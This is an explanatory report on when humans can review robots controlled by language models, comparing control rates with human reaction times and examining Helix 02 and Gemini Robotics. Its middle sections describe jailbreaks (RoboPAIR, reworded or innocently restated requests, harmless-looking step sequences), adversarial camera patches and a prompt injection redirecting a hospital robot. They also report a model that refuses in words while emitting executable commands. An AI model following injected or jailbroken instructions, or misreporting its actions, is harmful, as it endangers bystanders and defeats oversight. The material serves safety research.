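# Human review of fast robot control driven by language models

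## Control loops, control rates and the time a person needs

In human review of robot control, a person approves, supervises or checks what a robot does. The robots discussed here use language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to turn a request in ordinary words into physical movement. Many use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a language instruction into motion commands. Such a robot senses, computes and moves in a continuous cycle, often many times a second, so no person can approve each movement before it happens.

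A robot's output is motion, whereas a chatbot's text usually does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, point out that no content filter can put right a misapplied surgical tool after the fact. They add that a safety check can reach the correct decision too late to help. How much a person can review therefore depends heavily on how much time the robot's design leaves.

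### A hand reaching for a cup

In closed-loop control, a robot repeatedly measures the result of its motion and corrects its next command accordingly. For example, a robot arm picking up a cup gets the cup's position from a camera image, moves its hand a little way towards it, and measures again. If the hand has drifted two millimetres to the left, or somebody has nudged the cup, the next command corrects for the difference. The cycle repeats until the fingers close. An open-loop arm would compute the whole path from the first image and follow it without measuring again, which works as long as nothing moves unexpectedly.

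The control rate is the number of commands a control layer sends per second, in hertz (Hz). The time per command is one divided by the rate, so it is 5 seconds at 0.2 Hz, 1 second at 1 Hz, 100 milliseconds at 10 Hz, 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz, 5 milliseconds at 200 Hz and 1 millisecond at 1,000 Hz.

Different parts of the task call for different rates. According to *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where they are and what the task requires) changes at about 1 Hz, while reacting to contact, drift and moving objects takes 20 to 50 Hz. The paper's robot controller therefore has two loops. A large model refreshes its description of the scene slowly, and a smaller network reuses that description with fresh images to compute the motion.

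### From instruction to motor command

Between the request and the turning of a motor lie several levels of decision, and they run at very different speeds.

- The instruction is the person's request in ordinary language, such as "bring me the cup from the kitchen table".
- The plan is the list of steps that should fulfil it: go to the table, grasp the cup, come back, hand it over.
- A skill is one step as a behaviour the robot can carry out, for instance grasping a cup by its handle.
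- An action chunk is a short sequence of future motion commands that a model produces in one pass, often covering only a fraction of a second of that grasp.
- A motor command is a single target for the joints or the hand (a position, a speed, a torque) that holds until the next one replaces it.

Not every robot has all five. Many VLAs turn instructions and images directly into motion commands. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes hierarchical systems as having a vision-language planner on top and an "action expert" below it that generates the continuous motion. In the robot used in *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026), the planner ran at about 2 Hz and the layer below it at about 10 Hz.

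A single figure for a robot's speed can be misleading because it may describe only the lowest level of control. In one configuration in *DAM-VLA* (2026), the controller runs at 200 Hz, but the model generates new action chunks only 8 times a second, or 17 times in a faster setting. The humanoid controller Helix similarly runs a large higher-level model at 7 to 9 Hz and a small lower-level one at 200 Hz.

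The robot responds to a new camera image only once per chunk, however often its motors receive commands. Between two chunks, it typically follows commands that the model computed from an older image. Li and colleagues call this interval a blind spot. *TIDAL* (2026) gives about 400 milliseconds as the standard cycle and reports cutting it to about 110. If somebody moves the cup that the robot is reaching for just after a 400-millisecond cycle begins, the robot's hand keeps moving toward the cup's old position until the next cycle.

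A person can read only the upper levels, but these do not always govern the lower ones. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* examined a system whose planner wrote out waypoints (intermediate positions for the motion to follow) and found that erasing the waypoints' endpoints had little effect on task success. A person who approved those waypoints would have been approving something that hardly affected the motion.

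### The timing condition

A person can review an action before it takes effect only if there is time for everything the review involves:

time before the action takes effect > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to respond + communication delay

The communication delay is close to zero for someone standing beside the robot with a stop button. For a remote reviewer, it includes the time for the picture to reach the person and for the answer to reach the robot.

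Research on automated driving has a near equivalent in the "time budget", the time a driver has to take over when a car reaches the limits of its automation. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) treat the driver's takeover time as the lower limit of a sufficient budget and propose setting the budget at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Driving is also where researchers have most thoroughly timed people who, like a robot's supervisor, have to step in while a machine is moving.

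Simple reaction time, the time a person needs to make one prepared response to one expected signal, gives the lowest figure for human response time. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 1,469 adults in New Zealand aged 18 to 65. A black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants pressed a mouse button as fast as they could. Their mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. A reviewer who has to judge whether a robot's movement is wrong will need longer, because the participants had practised, knew what signal to expect, and had nothing to understand or decide.

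Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average times was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds where urgency was low. Within studies that compared conditions directly, using a handheld device lengthened takeover time by 1.33 seconds, and receiving a takeover request shortened it by 0.58 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over.

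Takeover times vary more when the takeover is not urgent. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. In simulated motorway traffic at 70 mph, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). However, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, reported by four manufacturers whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

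Set against the control rates, the two averages give the number of commands a robot issues while a person is still responding.

| Control rate | Commands during a simple reaction (231 ms) | Commands during an average takeover (2.72 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 Hz | fewer than 1 | about 3 |
| 10 Hz | about 2 | about 27 |
| 50 Hz | about 12 | 136 |
| 200 Hz | about 46 | 544 |
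| 1,000 Hz | 231 | 2,720 |

Motor commands fail the condition by a wide margin. They come every 5 milliseconds, while a bare reaction takes 231, and no training or better screen will close that gap. Action chunks are not much better, since a 400-millisecond cycle is longer than a bare reaction but less than the shortest of the 520 average times that Zhang and colleagues collected. One command every five seconds would leave enough time for their average driver but far too little for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study. Instructions and plans can meet the condition, as can a single skill preceded by a pause, because in these cases the robot can wait before it starts to move.

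Driver takeover times are a rough guide to how long a person needs to review a robot's plan. They are measured up to the driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one, and the driver is returning to a familiar task. Somebody reading an unfamiliar robot's plan will probably take longer, while an operator already touching the stop button may be quicker. Takeover times also have a long tail on the slow side, so a deadline set at the mean is too short for many people. In Liang and colleagues' review, outcomes improved once the time budget exceeded the predicted takeover time but worsened when the budget was unnecessarily long, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

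Slowing a robot down to a human pace is difficult because a learned controller is tied to the rate at which it was trained. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran models trained at 20 Hz in simulation at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 Hz. Averaged over those five rates, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 84.6%, and that of Cosmos Policy fell from 97.3% to 41.9%. These averages mix slower and faster rates, so they do not isolate the effect of slowing down. Even 5 Hz, the slowest rate tested, leaves only 200 milliseconds per command, which is less than a simple human reaction time.

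Outdated information also reduces performance. Yang and colleagues ran simulated tests in which the description of the scene was updated every two seconds, which is less than the average time a person needs to take over. A model whose training had assumed an up-to-date description completed 61.4% of its tasks under this condition. Training that included outdated descriptions raised this to 95.5%.

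### Before, during and after the action

A person may accept or reject the robot's list of steps before it starts to move (plan approval), or the robot may wait for permission before a particular action during operation (an action gate). In both forms of approval, the robot can stand still for as long as the person needs, provided that standing still is safe and the scene does not change.

A supervisor watches the robot's movement as a whole rather than judging single commands, and can intervene by stopping, correcting or taking over the robot while it is moving. The time available to intervene runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm. It may be seconds even when the commands are milliseconds apart, but it can also be very short. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 12 centimetres during a simple reaction and 1.4 metres during an average takeover.

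*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. Drivers who braked or steered began to do so before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, so they were often acting on their own judgement while the automation was still in control. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged, and in 78.5% of those the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. A supervisor therefore has to respond early enough to leave time for the machine to slow down, which adds another delay to the timing condition. The data include only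 cases where drivers stepped in, so they cannot show how often drivers failed to step in when they should have.

Reviewing a robot's actions afterwards means going through logs or recordings. The reviewer doesn't have to respond within milliseconds, and the review can change how the robot behaves next time, but it can't undo damage the robot has already done, such as breaking a cup.

A person is commonly said to be *in the loop* if the system waits for them to act, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself and they may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. By their definition, a robot that waits for a click before it grasps a cup has a person in the loop. A robot that announces the grasp and goes ahead after three seconds unless somebody objects has a person on the loop, though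 the two screens might look almost the same. If the person is slow, the first robot loses time and the second moves without a review.

One machine can combine these arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A person can still set the sensitivity or trigger distance of the emergency braking in advance, and revise it after seeing how the car behaves.

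A person is in the loop if the system waits for their response, even if they click "approve" for every decision without judging any of them. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is prepared for the task and can monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially. Frequent requests make approval without judgment more likely because of confirmation fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests repeat. A robot that asked before every action chunk would need 150 answers a minute to keep up a 400-millisecond cycle.

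## RoboPAIR and the step from harmful text to motion

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. When somebody jailbreaks a chatbot, the result is harmful text. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, showed that the result can also be harmful motion by a robot. Their attack, RoboPAIR, targeted language models that wrote plans or called whole skills, such as walking forward a metre. People can read both the plans and the skill calls, so the experiments show what information a human reviewer might have had.

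### The attack and its three targets

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a third model scores the reply for harmfulness, which the first model uses to revise its prompt. PAIR worked poorly against robots because its prompts tended to draw out information, such as a tutorial or a story, and any code it got back often called functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR tells the attacking model which commands the robot accepts and adds a check that the reply could run on that robot. For these systems, turning harmful text into harmful motion largely meant getting the output into a form the robot could execute.

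Robey and colleagues attacked three systems and had a different degree of access to each:

- Dolphins, a self-driving language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes a short video and a text prompt and answers with a driving plan. It is open-source, so the attacker had full access, including the model's weights.
- The Jackal, a small ground vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, had a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker could query the planner and knew its instructions and architecture, but could not bypass the robot's command interface or alter its lower-level control software.
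- The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree Robotics, passes spoken commands to GPT-3.5. The attacker could only talk to it. The researchers developed their prompts offline and then spoke them to the robot through a phone app.

The seven harmful tasks for Dolphins included driving into pedestrians on a crossing, driving off a bridge and running a red light. The Jackal and the Go2 shared another seven, including colliding with a person, knocking shelves onto someone, blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and covertly watching people. The researchers tried each method five times per task, or 35 times on each system. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

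| System | Direct request | Request reworded by hand | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

A perfect score on seven tasks does not mean that any harmful request would have succeeded, and five attempts at the same task are nearly repeats. The rewording column is perhaps more worrying than the last column, because a few simple wording changes did almost as well as the automated search. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists heavy computation and the need for extensive access to the model as limitations of attacks like RoboPAIR, but the reworded requests needed neither.

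### What moved, and what a person could have read

Dolphins received clips from a driving dataset and wrote plans, but it did not move a vehicle. An attack counted as successful if following the plan would have been dangerous. Some plans explicitly described hitting pedestrians, and anyone reading them would have rejected them. The plan for driving into a construction zone had three short lines: turn left, speed up, stay in the zone. Without the video, a reader could not have known that it was a construction zone.

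The Jackal did drive, but not all of its 35 successes ended in the physical act that the task described. In the researchers' example of the shelf task, the robot drove to the shelf, inspected it and then generated a sentence saying it would knock the shelf over. In the bomb task, it named a spot near a person as the best place for an explosion. Before each movement, the planner wrote out its reasoning and a list of steps in readable form, but the list covered only the next stage. When the task was to find a weapon, the first plan was to go to a shelf, map the area and plan again. The hammer appeared in the plan only after that trip, so a person who approved the first plan would have approved what looked like a harmless errand.

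With the Go2, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot physically performed the requested action. The robot ran the code that its language model generated, and one type of attack also got it to switch off its obstacle avoidance. For the "bomb delivery", it walked forward a metre and sat down. In the printed examples for entering a forbidden zone and for colliding with a person, the code was the same single command, to walk forward one metre. The text around the code mentioned the collision, but a reviewer who saw only the command would have had no reason to object. Robey and colleagues note that whether walking forward is harmful depends on whether a person is in the way.

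In the control architecture that Robey and colleagues describe, the model's output goes to the robot's command interface and sensor updates come back, with no step for a person to approve the output. The person at the Jackal's text interface, or speaking into the Go2's app, was the attacker. Two human experts evaluated the jailbreaks, but only to score the experiment.

The two robots could have met the timing condition, since a robot about to walk one metre can usually stand still while somebody reads the command and looks at the path. A car in traffic can't wait, so a reviewer of Dolphins' plans would have needed to answer before the car reached the junction.

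### Robot jailbreaks up to 2026

Later researchers have tested newer models on many more tasks, though usually without a physical robot. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots, a picture of a scene and an instruction, and asked it to answer "okay" or "deny". With no attack, it rejected 88% of the harmful instructions and accepted 98% of the benign ones. When attacked with RoboPAIR and given no added defence, it accepted 17% to 81% of the harmful instructions across six datasets.

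An attack that restates the harmful request in innocent words did even better, with acceptance rates of 94% to 99% on four of the six datasets. A human approver who read only the restated request might well have agreed to it too. However, no robot moved in these tests, and an "okay" does not show that a robot could have carried out the request.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring consequences in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They ran 300 unsafe household instructions in a 3D simulator and counted an attack as successful only if the simulated home ended up in the harmful state. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, RoboPAIR reached that state in 49.66% of cases, and four other attacks did so in 32% to 55%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the trends were largely the same with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025.

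These percentages show that the weakness persisted in models later than those in which Robey and colleagues found it. They can't be combined with the 35 out of 35 from 2024 to measure a trend, because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes a failure in which the model refuses a request in words but still generates executable instructions for it. A reviewer following only the conversation would see a refusal while the robot carried out the request. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found, in simulation and on a real robot arm, that steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful result. Approving steps one at a time would be a poor defence against this because the harm shows only in the sequence and its setting.

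### Attacks through the camera

All three systems in the 2024 experiments produced words or code before anything could move, but a VLA need not produce either. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model may expose no reasoning, plan or explicit description of the scene. An attacker can change the camera input without changing the instruction.

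In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Franka arm, a common research robot, was assigned to put a slice of bread into a basket. When the researchers placed a printed patch in the camera's view, the arm moved as the attacker had chosen and then stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In the study's benchmark tests, where the attacker had full access to the model, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. By the same measure, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so the malicious pattern accounts for about 60 of the 100 percentage points.

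Attackers do not always need full access. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that can be applied to different VLAs without knowledge of the model's architecture or the arm it controls. The patch substantially raised failure rates in simulation, and a defence from the same paper reduced its effect. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker observes only the opening moments of a task and then uses one fixed patch, which significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

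The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) places a patterned ball in the robot's workspace. The attack is designed using only the model's outputs and does not modify the model, the instruction or the robot's state. The pattern is also meant to look natural, which would make it harder for a person in the room to spot.

A reviewer would rightly approve the instruction to put the bread in the basket, because the request is legitimate, and there may be no plan to inspect. Only the patch or the arm's movement could reveal the attack, so the reviewer would have to watch the scene and step in while the arm was moving. The harm in these studies is modest, mainly failed tasks and an arm in the wrong place. It could grow over a longer task because, as Li and colleagues note, a single perception error can carry through a sequence of actions.

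### Chat, software agents and robots

A chatbot's text has no effect until a reader acts on it, and it stays the same while the reader thinks, so the only downside of taking ten minutes over it is the delay.

A software agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, send messages or change files. It can act before anyone has read its output. People can undo some of its actions, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but not others, such as leaking a password. Robey and colleagues treat robots as the physical version of such agents.

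A robot can also act before anyone reads its output, but the result is physical. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives examples such as opening a door, entering a room, recording a video and stopping an industrial process. A person can close the door again but cannot undo an injury, and even a reversible action may cause harm before anyone reverses it.

Robots also differ from chatbots in how a reviewer can recognise harm. The text of bomb-making instructions is usually enough to show that they are harmful, but a robot's command often has to be judged together with the robot's surroundings. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that an automatic check on a plan may miss a candle standing next to something flammable if it reads only text. A person who reads only the text may miss it too.

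### When the reader is the attacker

Human review of a chatbot's answer doesn't protect against a jailbreak when the reader is the person who wrote the attack. That reader has time to review the answer, but approves it because it is what they wanted. Adding a human reviewer to a robot is therefore not enough to stop jailbreaks, since the reviewer may also be the attacker.

An approval step would not have stopped the 2024 attacks on robots. If the Jackal had displayed its plan and waited for a click, the attacker at the keyboard would have approved it. Robey and colleagues say that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access to the robots, so the attacker might also have been the person nearest the stop button.

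Approval by somebody else could have helped. For example, a shop's robot that takes spoken orders from customers might send unusual ones to an employee. The employee would not want a customer to be hurt, but would need to know if somebody was standing in front of the robot. A request to approve "walk forward one metre" doesn't include that information, but a live camera view beside the command would show it.

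In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or a sign, and the model follows them. Here the user is a victim, and their review could help. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a document with hidden instructions may notice that the answer has nothing to do with the request.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe the equivalent for a hospital delivery robot. An operator sends the robot to Nurse Station 101 with a package of medicine. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as a change of orders and plans a route to Station 103 without collisions, excessive speed or dangerous movement. In a preliminary test of such diversions, two language models followed the injected instruction in 109 of 240 trials.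 The test did not include a robot or a simulator, so the figure covers only the models' planning.

Unlike a patch that corrupts the image, the notice leaves a readable trace, because the camera reads it correctly and the new destination appears in the plan. The operator who ordered the delivery could catch the change, but a colleague who sees only the new plan probably couldn't, because nothing in it looks wrong. Even the operator would need to know where the change came from, since the notice might be genuine. A screen showing "destination changed to Station 103 because of a notice in the corridor" would give them a reason to ring Station 101. Chepuri and Srivastava's remedy, a signed mission that every action has to match, does not depend on anyone noticing the change.

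Approval can therefore protect people from a manipulated robot only if the approver is honest and sees the fact that makes the action wrong. That fact is the original destination for the hospital robot and the person a metre away for the Go2. For the arm with the bread, the patch may come into view only after the operator approves the task.

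## Helix 02 and its three control speeds

Helix 02 is a control system for humanoid robots from Figure, a robotics company in California. It turns camera images and a request in words into whole-body movement, so a robot can walk, carry things and keep its balance at the same time. Figure has published the speeds of the system's two faster layers, so we can calculate how many commands the robot issues during a household task and what it would cost to have a person approve them.

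### From the request to the motors

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's announcement of the system, calls the layers System 2, System 1 and System 0, from slowest to fastest.

System 2 interprets the scene and the request, puts behaviours in order and passes goals down to System 1. Figure's examples of these behaviours include walking to the dishwasher and opening it, and carrying the bowls to the counter. System 2 does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

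System 1 turns the goals into joint targets, the positions the joints should move to. It uses the head cameras, cameras in the palms, fingertip sensors and the current positions of the joints. The palm cameras help when the hand blocks the head cameras' view of an object, and the fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams. Every 5 milliseconds, System 1 issues targets for the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and individual fingers.

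System 0 follows those targets while keeping the robot upright. Every millisecond, it uses the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base to compute a command for each actuator (a motor that moves a joint). It is a small network, with 10 million parameters, that Figure trained in simulation using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could in principle have read that code before running the robot, but would have to judge the network mainly by testing it.

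| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Rate | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Images of the scene, request in words | Goals for System 1, as lists of numbers | Not given for Helix 02; 7 to 9 Hz in the 2025 Helix | 111 to 143 ms at the 2025 rate |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, touch, joint positions, System 2's goals | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| System 0 | Joint state, motion of the base, System 1's targets | Actuator commands | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms |

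Figure's *Helix*, which announced the 2025 version, gives the rate of 7 to 9 Hz. That version controlled only the upper body. If System 2 still runs at that rate, System 1 issues 22 to 29 sets of joint targets for every new goal, and even System 2, the slowest layer, produces a goal in less time than a simple human reaction takes.

The 200 Hz rate may overstate how often System 1 makes a new decision. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which covers a parcel-handling version, describes a controller that outputs actions in chunks, but the Helix 02 announcement gives no chunk length.

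A newer version, Helix 2.5, followed in September 2026. Figure tested it on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports a success rate of 56% for whole tasks, against 9% for a comparable model without the same pretraining, and notes that these are company figures without independent peer review. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds that Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on its own data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model. The article gives no control rates, so it is unclear whether the three speeds have changed. In November, Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reported that the company had a still newer model, but did not explain how it controls the robot.

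### Sixty-one actions in four minutes

Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a video of a robot in a full-sized kitchen. The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, crosses the room, stacks the dishes in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. Figure says this took four minutes and 61 actions, with no resets or human intervention.

This performance is the company's claim. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout.

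The rest is arithmetic on Figure's numbers. Four minutes are 240 seconds, so:

- at 200 Hz, System 1 issues 240 × 200 = 48,000 joint-target updates;
- at 1,000 Hz, System 0 issues 240 × 1,000 = 240,000 actuator updates;
- with 61 actions, the robot starts a new one every 240 ÷ 61 = 3.9 seconds on average, and each covers nearly 790 joint-target updates.

If a person had to approve each of the 61 actions and needed five seconds to read a short description, look at the scene and click, the approvals would add 305 seconds to a 240-second task. The task would then take just over nine minutes, and the robot would spend more than half of that time waiting. If the person needed only 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in driving studies, the approvals would still add 166 seconds.

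Even at one simple reaction each, approving the 48,000 joint-target updates would take about three hours of uninterrupted clicking.

An approval adds proportionally less time when it covers more movement. Infobae reports that in tests of Helix 2.5, the robot had up to three minutes to fold each towel and up to one minute to put away each toy. If it used all of that time, a five-second approval would add less than 3% per towel and about 8% per toy. In the dishwasher task, where an action lasts 3.9 seconds on average, a five-second approval for each action more than doubles the time.

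The 305 seconds are also based on the assumption that the robot can stop neatly between actions. Older humanoids often did, because they had separate controllers for walking and handling objects. They would walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure calls these handovers between controllers slow and brittle, and designed Helix 02 to avoid them. But they were convenient points to ask a reviewer for approval, because the robot was already standing still and about to begin a separate step.

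The dishwasher robot closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands are full. If a request for approval came while it was standing on one leg, it would have to either put its foot down first or keep balancing until the answer arrived. Slowing down, waiting in a stable position and starting again would take time that is not included in the 305 seconds.

### Goals that a person cannot read

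If Figure slowed System 2 to one goal every ten seconds, a person would have time to review each goal but still could not read it, because System 2 passes its goals to System 1 as latent vectors. These are lists of numbers that one part of a neural network computes and another part uses as input.

Figure describes this in most detail for the 2025 Helix, where System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It compresses the camera image, the position of the wrists and fingers, and the spoken or written command into a single vector. System 1, a network with 80 million parameters, combines this vector with what it extracts from its own, more recent camera images and computes the movement.

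The numbers in the vector have no assigned meanings because Figure trained System 1 and System 2 together on recorded demonstrations, without specifying what any entry should represent. Whenever the predicted movement differed from the demonstrated one, the correction changed System 1 and also passed back through the vector to change System 2. The vector therefore came to contain whatever helped System 1 reproduce the movement. A reviewer who saw 0.31, −1.72, 0.08 and so on (an invented example) could not tell whether the robot was about to pick up a cup or a knife.

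Engineers could try to train another network to translate the vector into words. System 1 would still act on the vector, though, so a mistaken translation would mislead the reviewer without changing the robot's movement.

The link between the two layers also has no natural place for a person to approve or reject a goal. In the 2025 Helix, System 2 keeps overwriting one vector in shared memory, and System 1 uses whichever vector is there without waiting for a new one. If a person held back a new vector for approval, System 1 would keep acting on the previous goal 200 times a second. A working action gate would have to replace that goal with an instruction to hold still.

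Holding vectors back would also make them out of date. Figure trained the 2025 Helix with a time offset between the two systems' inputs to match the delay between them on the real robot. A wait of several seconds for a human answer would be far longer than the fraction of a second System 2 normally takes.

A person can still read the original request. The 2025 Helix produces one other readable output, an estimate of the percentage of the task completed, which makes it easier to link one behaviour to the next. A supervisor might use that estimate to notice that the robot is stuck, but can't use it to tell what the robot will do next.

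### Layers that exchange words

Other developers use ordinary language between the layers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models split the work between a reasoning model, which plans, and a VLA, which moves the robot. In the 2025 version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA could also write out its reasoning in words before moving the robot.

Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the system's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks with several steps and talks to people, while a VLA below it controls the movement. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a humanoid that was told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot picked up the can, walked to the shelves and placed it in the bin. A reviewer could check such an instruction by confirming that the room has a green bin and that the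 can should go there. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version of the VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

ER 2 can also work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Innovation Post presents this as a way to remove the pauses in which earlier robots stood still to compute. Those pauses would have been an obvious time for a person to approve the next step. But if a screen displays the next step early, a person could review it while the robot finishes the current one, and the robot might not have to wait. A five-second review would still be too slow for steps as short as those in the dishwasher task, but it would fit easily into a step that lasts a minute.

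Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops models for many kinds of robot, also uses language to link planning and movement. Its *π0.5* (2025) introduced a VLA meant to work in unfamiliar settings. The model first outputs a subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the motion for it.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a system with more parts. A high-level policy chooses the next step in the task and outputs it as a subtask instruction in words. A world model then generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of that subtask. The VLA receives the instruction and the picture, together with settings for the desired speed and quality, and generates the movement.

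A person could read the instruction and look at the picture, and the picture may be more useful. "Put the basket on the counter" does not specify where on the counter, but a picture might show the basket next to a hot stove. A reviewer who saw only the sentence would also miss part of the VLA's input. However, the picture shows only the intended result, not the path the arm will take.

### Whether the words determine the motion

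Reading a model's text helps a reviewer only if the robot's movement depends on that text. A subtask instruction can influence the motion if the VLA receives it as input, but an explanation produced alongside the motion may have no influence on it. Even an input instruction may have little effect, because a network can learn to rely on the camera image and largely ignore the text.

One way to test this is to change only the words and see whether the motion changes accordingly. If the instruction changes from "pick up the cup" to "pick up the knife" and the robot still picks up the cup, a person who approved the instruction had no control over the outcome. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* applied a similar test to written waypoints and found that they mattered little.

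π0.7 offers some evidence that words can steer a robot. Physical Intelligence asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance for which it had collected no demonstrations of this task. Given that single request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. When a person talked it through the task step by step, it did much better. The company then used instructions from repeated coaching to train the high-level policy, which could afterwards produce the steps itself, and the robot performed the task without a coach.

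More detailed words therefore led to different and better movement, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored them. However, the company calls this a demonstration, and its announcement gives no success rates for the air fryer. The instructions were also sensible for the scene. A reviewer would need to know what happens when the words call for a different action from the one suggested by the camera image or shown in the generated picture.

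Words can also determine what a robot attempts without determining what it achieves. Innovation Post reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, the humanoid Apollo succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. The two instructions are equally clear, and a person would have no reason to reject either. The difference lies in the finger movements, which the instructions do not describe.

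A planner's reports on work in progress can be wrong too. In one test, ER 2 had to place a task's progress in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It did better at recognising when an action should stop or was complete, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A supervisor who relied on the progress reports instead of watching the robot would often misjudge how far it had got.

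Words are a better basis for review than a latent vector because a person can at least object to them. But the approval would mean little unless the developer showed that changing or withholding the instruction changes what the robot does.

### Where review could fit

The request is the easiest thing to review. One five-second approval before the dishwasher task would make it about 2% longer. A person could then stop a plainly wrong request, such as loading dishes that are already clean, but all 61 actions would still be left to the robot.

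A list of stages would give the person more to judge. Figure's description of the video names five stages: walking to the dishwasher, unloading it, crossing the room, stacking the dishes in the cabinets, and loading and starting the machine. If the person took five seconds to approve each one, the task would take 25 seconds longer, or about 10%. Each stage would still contain about 12 actions and 9,600 joint-target updates on average, so the person would be approving a goal and trusting the robot with the details. Figure's announcement describes no pause for such approvals. A designer would have to add a way for the robot to stand safely while it waits, and a planner that writes the stages in words, since System 2's vectors could not serve as the text.

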